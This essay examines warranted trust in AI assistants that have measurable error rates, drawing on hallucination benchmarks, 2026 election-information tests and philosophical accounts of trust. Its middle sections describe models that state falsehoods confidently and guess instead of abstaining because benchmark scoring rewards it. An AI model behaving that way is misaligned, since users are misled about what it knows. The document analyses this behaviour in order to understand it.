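# Warranted trust in AI assistants that are known to make errors

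## What it means for an assistant to have a known error rate

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text how likely any sequence of words is. Assistants answer most everyday questions correctly, and researchers can measure how often they answer wrongly.

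Suppose a voter asks an assistant for the last day to register in her state, and it replies with a date. She has read that assistants get about one in seven questions of this kind wrong. That error rate describes assistants in general, but she can't use it to tell whether this date is right, because assistants state wrong dates as fluently as right ones. She can act on the date, check it on the state's election website, or ignore it.

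Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 82% knew that the models produce convincing falsehoods, and 68% said they had come across some. The researchers recruited participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the general public may well be less aware of the problem.

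### The terms

An assistant's error rate is the share of a stated set of questions that it answers incorrectly, and its accuracy is the share it answers correctly. The two need not add up to 100%, because an assistant can also abstain, meaning decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for errors delivered with confidence, so a wrong date offered as a guess would not count.

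A person relies on an assistant when they act as if it will perform as expected, whether or not they believe it will. Trust is an attitude of accepting that one is vulnerable to whatever one relies on, and philosophers disagree about what exactly it adds to reliance.

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these misuse and disuse in their work on people who operate automated machinery. The corresponding attitudes are overtrust, which is trusting a system more than its abilities warrant, and undertrust, which is trusting it less. Ryser and colleagues take these two terms from John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation. If one answer in seven is wrong, a voter who accepts every answer will sometimes miss a deadline, while a voter who rejects every answer loses six good ones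 for each bad one she avoids.

### How researchers measure the rate

An error rate is always measured on a particular set of questions. SimpleQA, a widely used set, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. A human or machine grader compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or an abstention. This is nearly mechanical for dates and names, but for longer replies the grader has to decide how to mark a paragraph that is accurate but misleading. That decision can double the error rate, as a test of election answers described below shows.

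A measured error rate also depends on which questions happened to be sampled. If the questions are independent draws from one pool, the 95% margin of error around a measured rate p on n questions is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a measured rate of 14%, the margin is about seven percentage points either way with 100 questions and about one with 4,326. This margin covers only sampling error, not the chance that the user's question is of a harder kind than those in the test.

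The rule for abstentions matters more than the margin. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered SimpleQA questions under two conditions. In the first, the model answered each question in the ordinary way. In the second, it produced two independent responses and judged whether they agreed, giving the first response if they did and abstaining if they didn't. Readers can calculate from the published scores how many responses were right, wrong and withheld.

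One row of the table below gives a "hallucination rate" from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so a rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of all answers were false.

| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Ordinary answers | Abstains when two responses disagree |
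|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 49% | 42% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 44% | 14% |
| Abstained | 7% | 44% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 47% | 25% |
| Wrong, of responses not correct ("hallucination rate") | 86% | 24% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 5 | 28 |

The ordinary GPT-5 is seven percentage points more accurate than the cautious version, but the cautious version gives about a third as many wrong answers. Even for the cautious version alone, the failure rate depends on how abstentions are counted. It is 58% if they count as failures, 25% if they are excluded, and 14% if only wrong answers count as failures but all questions stay in the denominator. All three figures correctly describe the same responses, so a user who sees only a percentage can't tell which one it is.

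Refusals can also reverse a model's ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models recommend nonexistent software packages when writing code, based on almost 40,000 responses per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names as a share of all packages mentioned, at 5.02%, compared with 3.63% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate as a share of responses, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts and refusals contain no package names.

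### Error rates in 2026

The newest figures for leading models on hard factual questions come from the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's test, which covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who wants the most right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better for someone who wants the answers they get to be right.

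This is fast progress. When the benchmark first appeared, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) listed GPT-5 as one of the two most accurate models, at 39%, with a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it answered about half of all questions incorrectly. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison understates the improvement, and the 22% is not an estimate of how often Claude Fable 5.1 makes mistakes in everyday use.

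Models still differ a great deal in how often they abstain. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic-centred models, includes results on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Two of the three frontier models in the comparison guessed on almost every question they did not answer correctly. The six Jais models mostly abstained in such cases, though these results come from their own developers.

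An October 2026 test is closer to the voter's question. It covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and the firm Dewey Digital took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear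 factual error or a misleading claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how they handle such questions, but neither account responds to the test or measures the same thing. An October 20 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now links to official sources and takes deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 92% and 95%, respectively, of more than 600 test prompts about the midterms. A search makes a current answer more likely but doesn't show that the answer was right.

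Other election tests from the same year found error rates far from 13.9%. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center found that verifiable factual errors fell to 0% by winter 2026 for both Google's AI (from 6.9% the previous fall) and ChatGPT (from 8.2%). Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete candidate lists for nearly 90% of queries about races for governor. An incomplete list can mislead a voter without containing a false statement, so a check for factual errors can miss it. The three tests used different questions, services, dates and definitions of an error, so averaging their results would be a mistake.

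### Why the rate is not zero

Developers train a language model in stages, and errors have a different explanation at each stage. In pretraining, the model learns the probabilities of text from a large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more helpful and accurate.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated pretrained model must sometimes state falsehoods. Calibration here concerns the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, rather than the usual match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. The result covers arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from a pattern, such as the birthdays of private people. As Kalai and colleagues restate it, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the model should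 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the total probability of items that don't appear in it. A model that reproduces the statistics of its corpus will write birthdays for people it has no data on, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong. Capitals of countries appear often in the corpus, so the bound doesn't imply errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

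In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the result to errors of every kind, by comparing the task of producing valid text with the task of recognising it. Kalai and colleagues give the bound in this form:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is its error rate when it is used to classify texts as valid or invalid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. It is tested on a mix of half real text and half randomly drawn errors.

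The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each error it accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces that error with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The valid texts it rejects make up some share of real language, and a calibrated model must give the same total probability to all the texts below the cut-off. The valid texts among them can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest goes to errors. So a model that is bad at recognising valid statements of some kind will also produce false ones of that kind.

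The theorem generously assumes a training corpus without errors, though real corpora contain many. The bound is meaningful only when δ is small and plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. Most importantly, it describes the model just after pretraining, so it sets no minimum error rate for the assistant that the voter uses. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, though it would be a terrible model of language. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* can say both that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no findable answer, and that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

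Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive post-training to the way the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks that the 2026 paper reviews, only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

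If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. When the experimenters stated penalties of three and nine points in the prompt, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

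This second argument is about incentives and doesn't prove what any developer does. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that developers select models by these scores. It also assumes that the model has some usable signal of which answers are doubtful, which better incentives could build on. Yona and colleagues suspect that this signal is too weak to separate true answers from false ones cleanly. If so, a model that abstains enough to avoid nearly all errors must also withhold many correct answers. GPT-5 showed a tradeoff of this kind on SimpleQA, where the consistency check removed about thirty wrong answers per hundred questions but also seven right ones.

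## Whether an assistant can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose developers cut the error rate on voting questions from one in seven to one in twenty, and the voter read about it. She might say that she now trusts the assistant. Many philosophers would reply that she can only rely on it, as she does on an alarm clock, however low the error rate gets. They think trust makes sense only toward someone with motives or commitments. Others think that people trust objects all the time. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it also bears on how knowing the error rate affects the voter's attitude, and on whether anyone has wronged her if the date turns out to be false.

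### Reliance and betrayal

Richard Holton wrote in 1994 that to rely on an event, a person only has to plan on it happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people can do that while doubting that the event will happen.

So a person can rely on an assistant even when she knows its error rate. The voter can think there is one chance in twenty that the date is wrong and still leave her registration until the day before. She would stop relying on the assistant only if she stopped planning around its answer, for instance by looking up the deadline and using that instead.

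What trust adds to reliance is harder to define. Much of the modern discussion starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that to trust someone is to rely on their good will. In one of its examples, someone has poisoned some of the food in a shop. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, and they may rely on other shoppers' fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust those shoppers. Another example is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

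Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance by asking whether it would make sense to feel betrayed by a failure. If an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be late and annoyed, but it wouldn't make sense for her to feel betrayed, so she was only relying on it.

Baier's account gives the right answer about the clock but has trouble with confidence tricksters, as Holton pointed out. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, imagines the fraudster Bernie Madoff telling a prospective investor that he has most of the capital for a deal, and that they will both miss a great opportunity unless she puts in her money. Madoff is relying on her good will but doesn't trust her, and it would be ridiculous for him to feel betrayed if she turned him down. So relying on someone's good will isn't enough for trust. It may not be necessary either, since, as Onora O'Neill points out, a patient can trust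 a doctor's professionalism while expecting no good will.

Holton proposed that a person who trusts takes the "participant stance". She treats the other person as a free agent who can deserve praise or blame, and she is ready to feel betrayed. Cogley argues that this still allows Madoff to count as trusting his victim. He adds the condition that the person who trusts must believe the other person owes her good will. Madoff doesn't meet it, because he knows that his victim owes him none.

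Russell Hardin (2002) based trust on self-interest instead. On his account, people trust a friend with a vase if they expect her to look after it because she wants to keep the friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an employer might treat the women working for him well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. Self-interest would lead him to look after most of their interests, but they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew why he did it.

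On Katherine Hawley's 2014 account, trusting someone with a task means believing that she is committed to it and relying on her to follow through. It doesn't require her to have any particular motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who regularly eats the leftovers relies on the colleague but doesn't trust him to bring food. If the two have planned to eat together, though, the colleague owes an apology if he brings no lunch. Hawley counts commitments broadly, including unspoken ones and ones that come with a role. Her account also implies, correctly it seems, that Madoff doesn't trust the investor, because he doesn't think she has committed herself to anything yet.

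On all these accounts competence matters too. Cogley quotes Karen Jones's remark that "the incompetent deserve our trust almost as little as the malicious." A bad record can end trust even when nobody doubts the commitment. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, describes Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important work dinner and then learns that the caterers are sincere but have a terrible record. It is too late to make other arrangements, so she still relies on them, and she still believes they are committed to delivering on time. But she now expects the food to be late, so it seems wrong to say that she trusts them, although by Hawley's definition she does. Tallant concludes that trust also requires a belief that the other party would do what is needed if called upon.

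An error rate bears on that last belief. With an error rate of one in twenty, the voter can reasonably expect any given answer to be right, so she is much better off than Elizabeth. But if trust also needs good will or a commitment, a low error rate can't supply it, just as making a clock more accurate doesn't give it either one. A better delivery record could restore Elizabeth's trust because the caterers already have a commitment to her.

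### The argument against trusting AI

Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley both argued in 2020 that AI belongs with the clock. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning that the two share with several other writers:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has good will, or keeps to moral obligations toward the person who trusts it.
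2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan recommends that people talk about reliable AI instead of "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guiding idea of those guidelines "conceptual nonsense". They think AI can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number can't have a colour. Their conclusion would therefore be the same for an assistant that was never wrong and for one that was always wrong.

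O'Neill's doctor shows that the first premise would be too strong if it required good will. But good will is only one of the options the premise allows, and a defender can appeal instead to obligation or commitment, which doctors have and assistants seem to lack. A more serious objection is that trust needn't be directed at an agent. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and Tallant argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t* that people really do trust ladders to hold their weight.

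One reply is that "trust" also has a weaker sense. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will work out, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other person ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. A failure can betray affective trust but only disappoint predictive trust. The voter can then say that she trusts the assistant, and Ryan and Hatherley can restrict their conclusion to affective trust. The reply works only if trust in objects is no more than reliance plus prediction.

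The second premise describes AI systems, so it could stop being true if they change. Jones held in 1996 that people can trust only agents, but she explicitly included artificial ones. Zanotti and colleagues answer that artificial agents with consciousness and free will are a conjecture, while the debate is about the systems people use now. Georg Starke and co-authors avoid this objection by weakening the concept of an intention enough that artificial systems could have one, although the weaker the concept, the less it resembles what Baier meant.

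Hawley's account suggests an objection that doesn't depend on consciousness or a new concept of intention. She allows for commitments that come with a role, and an assistant that a company offers to the public as a source of answers arguably has one. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that an AI system can't have an obligation to act in a user's best interest because it only performs tasks according to human instructions. This reason is weak, since employees also follow instructions and still have obligations. A better reason is that it's hard to see what an assistant could owe the voter after giving her a wrong date. It has nothing to compensate her with, and it would lose nothing by apologizing.

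Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also call it absurd to say that a human can be vulnerable toward an AI, meaning that she accepts it might betray her. This is plausible for betrayal, but the voter is certainly vulnerable to the assistant's mistakes. If trust requires only reliance and vulnerability to a failure, her reliance on the assistant counts as trust.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only which attitude makes sense, and people may have a different one. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis accept that users often take the participant stance toward voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They attribute this partly to design, because companies build these assistants to hold conversations and encourage intimacy, and the assistants usually give answers with no sign of uncertainty. So a user may be ready to feel betrayed by an assistant that, on Holton's view, she should only rely on.

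### Trust as not questioning

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, agrees that trust is more than reliance, but thinks one form of trust requires no motives or commitments from the thing trusted. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but checks it before each step, whereas on pavement she trusts the ground and walks without thinking about it.

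Nguyen had a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control of the car. Afterwards Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but could not stop being suspicious of them. If trust were only reliance plus a belief about people's good will, Nguyen's trust in other drivers would not have changed.

The attitude has two layers, a disposition to accept right away that the thing will work and a disposition to deflect doubts about it. Both come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can override them. People need this attitude because they can't examine everything they depend on. A climber who keeps worrying about the rope has less attention for the climb.

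Nguyen also explains why some objects seem to betray their users and others don't. If a shelf collapses, its owner is annoyed. If her car's steering or her memory fails, she reacts more sharply, because she had made it part of how she acts and thinks. She is complaining that a part of her has stopped working as it should, which doesn't imply that the steering did anything morally wrong.

Nguyen's example of Esi shows how a person could keep an unquestioning attitude while knowing that one answer in twenty is wrong, though the two seem hard to combine. Esi researches how memory fails and accepts that her own memory is fallible. But she doesn't question particular memories, such as the time of her doctor's appointment, so she still trusts her memory. The voter could likewise know the error rate, and even worry about it in general, and still act on each date without questioning it.

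Esi, though, can't do without her memory, while the voter can look up a deadline in a minute. Nguyen also allows that general doubts may spread to particular cases, and at an error rate of one in twenty, someone who asks ten questions a day will get a wrong answer every second day on average. Nobody would keep trusting ground that gave way that often. But people notice when the ground gives way, whereas a false deadline looks just like a true one. The voter's trust could therefore survive many errors, so it is poor evidence that the assistant deserves it.

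A less trusting attitude may suit the voter better. In Nguyen's scheme, people distrust something if they actively question it, as most do with icy ground. They "non-trust" it if they are open to questioning it but do so only when a reason for doubt comes up, which is Nguyen's attitude to the average hiking path. Trust can also be limited to a domain, so the voter could trust an assistant to explain how a primary works and still question every date it gives her.

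In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe trust as a stance that people must have before they can form justified beliefs at all, and that they take toward other people, objects and their own senses. Trust in an assistant because of its measured error rate can't be this basic, since it depends on evidence. But measuring the error rate presupposes some trust of this kind, such as a grader's trust in her own eyes when she compares an answer with the reference answer.

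### Trust as relying without monitoring

Zanotti and colleagues describe an account of trust that Andrea Ferrario and colleagues developed for doctors who use medical AI. On this account, trust is a doctor's willingness to rely on the system without seeking or processing more information about how well it can do the job. The definition doesn't involve motives or obligations. At first the doctor merely relies on the system, and she keeps revising her beliefs about its performance as she uses it and talks to experts and other users. She trusts it once she stops revising those beliefs and still relies on it. Ferrario and colleagues call this simple trust, or reflective trust if she also believes that her trust is justified.

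A known error rate fits this account because it helps determine how much monitoring is still worthwhile. Trust saves the doctor more effort the less she monitors. She might stop monitoring altogether at one error in a thousand, but she has good reason to keep a close watch at one in seven.

The definition, however, concerns information about the system, not checks of single answers. Strictly speaking, a voter who looks up the newest error rate every month is still monitoring, while one who learned the rate last year and has not checked it since is trusting. Going by last year's figure is risky with current assistants. In the States United Democracy Center's tests, ChatGPT's rate of factual errors about elections fell to zero within months. If the rate rose as quickly, a user who had stopped checking it would be far too confident.

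Philosophers who think that only agents are proper objects of trust also tend to think that monitoring undermines trust. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. Someone who secretly follows a friend's car to make sure he drives straight home no longer seems to trust him to do so. But a person can prepare for failure and still trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car. Similarly, the voter can register a week before the date the assistant gave, which limits the damage from a small error without any checking of the answer.

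But a person may monitor less without trusting more. Cogley imagines a wife who decides not to check up on her unfaithful husband, because obsessing about him would make it harder to hide her distress from their children. She isn't sure he has changed, so she is gambling rather than trusting him. Similarly, the voter might leave a date unchecked because she's in a hurry. Ferrario and colleagues could say she lacks reflective trust, since she doesn't believe her reliance is justified. But on their account she would still seem to have simple trust, which is hard to accept if she thinks the date may well be wrong.

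Zanotti and colleagues doubt that examples can settle whether the absence of monitoring is enough for trust. Philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so they have no agreed cases to test a definition against.

Ramón Alvarado argued in 2022 that AI systems are above all tools for producing and handling knowledge, so the only trust they could deserve is epistemic trust, or trust in something as a source of knowledge. An assistant's error rate on a test is directly relevant to this kind of trust, as long as the user's questions resemble those in the test.

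Zanotti and colleagues think that accounts based only on performance leave out too much. They propose a separate notion of trust for AI, based on what people want the idea of trustworthy AI for. This notion covers both reliability and ethical features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They argue that trust in AI and trust in people still have a common core, since in both cases the person who trusts is vulnerable, faces a risk and needs more than reliability as a guarantee.

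On this view, a low error rate is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI. The main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems often match or outperform doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. A critic could answer that these systems are just less reliable for patients with dark skin, and that a separate error rate for each group would reveal the problem. But separate error rates wouldn't address the other worries behind this view, such as who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached it. The proposal introduces a second concept of trust for AI but doesn't refute Ryan and Hatherley, since it leaves open whether AI could ever meet the conditions of the first.

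### Who has let the voter down

If the voter misses the deadline because the assistant gave her a wrong date, the assistant hasn't betrayed her on Baier's, Holton's or Hawley's account. She can be disappointed in it, as she would be in a clock, and rely on it less in future. On Nguyen's account it can make sense for her to feel betrayed if she had come to use the assistant as unthinkingly as she uses her memory, though even then she has no moral complaint against it.

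A moral complaint would have to be against people. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that when a phone fails and its owner feels betrayed, the feeling is really about the manufacturer. Nguyen replies that trust in a thing is often separate from trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know the rope's history, not the manufacturer's intentions. Machine-learning systems also behave in ways their developers don't fully understand. This is a good reason to judge an assistant by its record rather than by its developer's intentions, but it doesn't show that the developer is blameless when the assistant fails.

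Stamatiou and Karakonstantis cite a news report about a couple who sued Google because Google Maps had led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers seriously injured and robbed them. Navigation apps don't claim to protect drivers from crime, so on Hawley's account it matters whether Google had still committed itself, perhaps implicitly, to keeping drivers out of such neighbourhoods.

If a company truthfully publishes that one in twenty of its assistant's answers is wrong, a single wrong date doesn't by itself break any commitment to the voter. She has reason to be disappointed but not to feel betrayed. If the company says one in twenty but knows the rate is one in seven, it has misled her about how far she could count on any of the answers, including the correct ones.

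## What makes trust warranted

Suppose the voter believes a company's false claim that its assistant gets only one answer in twenty wrong. She has a good reason to trust the assistant, but it doesn't deserve that much trust. Her brother, who has never read about error rates, uses the first assistant listed in the app store, which happens to be the most accurate one for voting questions. It isn't obvious which of them has warranted trust, because "warranted" has several meanings.

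Carolyn McLeod's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust distinguishes three ways trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if it is rational, for example because the person trusting has good evidence. It is well-grounded if the trusted person or thing really is trustworthy. It is plausible if the conditions that trust requires exist at all, which they don't between people who feel only antagonism toward each other. Ryan and Hatherley's argument against trusting AI is about plausibility. If "trust" has a sense that fits a ladder or an AI assistant, we still have to ask whether trust in the assistant is justified and whether it is well-grounded.

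The voter's trust is justified, unlike her brother's, because she reasoned better than he did. He is still less likely to miss the deadline, because his trust is well-grounded and hers is not.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be able to state what justifies her trust. Internalists think she must have access to her reasons. Hardin, for instance, describes someone who roughly estimates how trustworthy the other person is and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in. Externalists think trust is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who has used one assistant for years may have a good sense of its weak spots without being able to describe them, and an externalist can still call her trust justified. McLeod objects that when a lot is at stake, people sometimes ought to be able to defend their decision to trust. A published error rate helps in such cases because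 anyone can cite it.

Trust between people can also be rational because of its effect on the person trusted. Someone may trust a colleague who has let them down before, hoping that he will live up to that trust. An assistant won't become more accurate because the voter is counting on it, so her trust has to rest on evidence about how well it performs.

McLeod writes that well-grounded trust eliminates the danger of trusting. This claim is too strong for a machine with a known error rate, unless only an infallible machine is trustworthy. An assistant that is right 95% of the time may well deserve trust and still give a voter the wrong date. Anyone who calls it trustworthy therefore has to say what it can be trusted to do.

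### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of trust on risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it only if she thinks that a wrong score is possible and would be bad for her. If she already knows the answer, she doesn't depend on the score, so the question of trust doesn't arise. The paper therefore rejects experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

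Trust in an AI, on this account, is always trust in a contract, which means some behaviour that the user expects from the model in a given context. Accuracy can be a contract, and so can privacy or equal treatment of different races. The psychologist Robert Hoffman trusted his word processor with simple documents but was confident that it would crash on long ones. Jacovi and colleagues would say that he trusted it to one contract and distrusted it to another. They then define three terms:

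1. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
2. A person trusts a model to a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions.
3. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, at least in theory, change her trust by changing the model's capability.

The idea of a contract comes from Hawley's commitment account, but a model can meet these definitions without making any commitment. It only has to be capable, and any obligation belongs to its developer.

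Jacovi and colleagues' main example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and accurate models, so the two often go together. But the user's trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never gives her a bad result, because she would trust it just as much if its predictions were worse. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

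Distrust is likewise warranted if it results from the model's inability to keep a contract. Such distrust can be useful, because a user who knows what a flawed model can't do can still use it for other tasks.

Warranted trust can have two kinds of cause. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the model reaches its decisions, just as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches her idea of good reasoning. If she learns that a model decides partly by counting commas, she has reason to trust it less. Intrinsic trust in an assistant is hard to establish because its explanation of an answer is more text from the same model, and may not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

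Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, just as people trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from real use or results on a test set. Trust based on an error rate is extrinsic, so it can only be as good as the test. The reference answers must be correct, the questions must resemble the ones users will ask, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and a good score must mean that the model can do what users trust it to do.

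The account also suggests an experiment for finding out whether trust is warranted:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change indicates how far the trust was warranted. One difficulty is how to measure trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments about equally after advice from either. Measuring trust with a questionnaire could therefore give a different result from recording behaviour.

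The result can also depend on how long the experiment runs. If the voter trusts an assistant because of its published error rate, secretly making the assistant less accurate this afternoon won't change her trust tonight. Her trust will change only after someone retests the assistant and she reads the new figure. In a short experiment, her trust would count as unwarranted even though it depends on the assistant's performance. A longer experiment would reveal that dependence, provided that testers keep checking the assistant and she keeps reading their results.

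### Trust that matches capability

Engineers who study automation usually ask whether a person trusts a machine the right amount, and pay less attention to what caused the trust. The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Trust should match what the machine can do, so that people neither misuse the machine nor neglect it.

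Trust can match capability in several respects. Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the agreement between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the level of capability. Suppose three assistants answer 70%, 80% and 90% of voting questions correctly. Someone who expects 79%, 80% and 81% is right on average but has poor resolution. Expecting 80%, 90% and 100% would show excellent resolution but overestimate each assistant by ten points.

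Specificity is how closely trust matches differences in reliability within one machine. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to how well it works, so the voter might trust an assistant's explanation of primaries more than its dates. With high temporal specificity, her trust also changes as the assistant's reliability changes, so she doesn't rely on its good record after it stops working well. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't notice or intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

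Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people can base their trust on. Performance is what the machine does, process is how it does it, and purpose is why its designers built it. An error rate is information about performance. The voter who knows that ChatGPT takes election deadlines from Democracy Works has information about process, and so has a reason to trust those deadlines more than the assistant's other answers. Performance roughly corresponds to extrinsic causes of trust, and process to intrinsic ones. Purpose has no counterpart in Jacovi and colleagues' account, because they treat trust in a developer's intentions as trust between people.

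The philosophers' and the engineers' terms differ in meaning, though writers often treat them as equivalent. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes "well-grounded trust" as the philosophers' name for calibrated trust, and Jacovi and colleagues remark that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated. But a person can trust a trustworthy assistant too much, which makes her trust well-grounded but badly calibrated. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that calibrated trust need not be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense either.

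### Which contract an assistant can keep

An assistant that sometimes makes mistakes can be trustworthy for some contracts but not others. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the term "trustworthiness profile" for the set of contracts a system should meet. Users rarely see such a profile, so they may assume a contract the developer never meant to offer.

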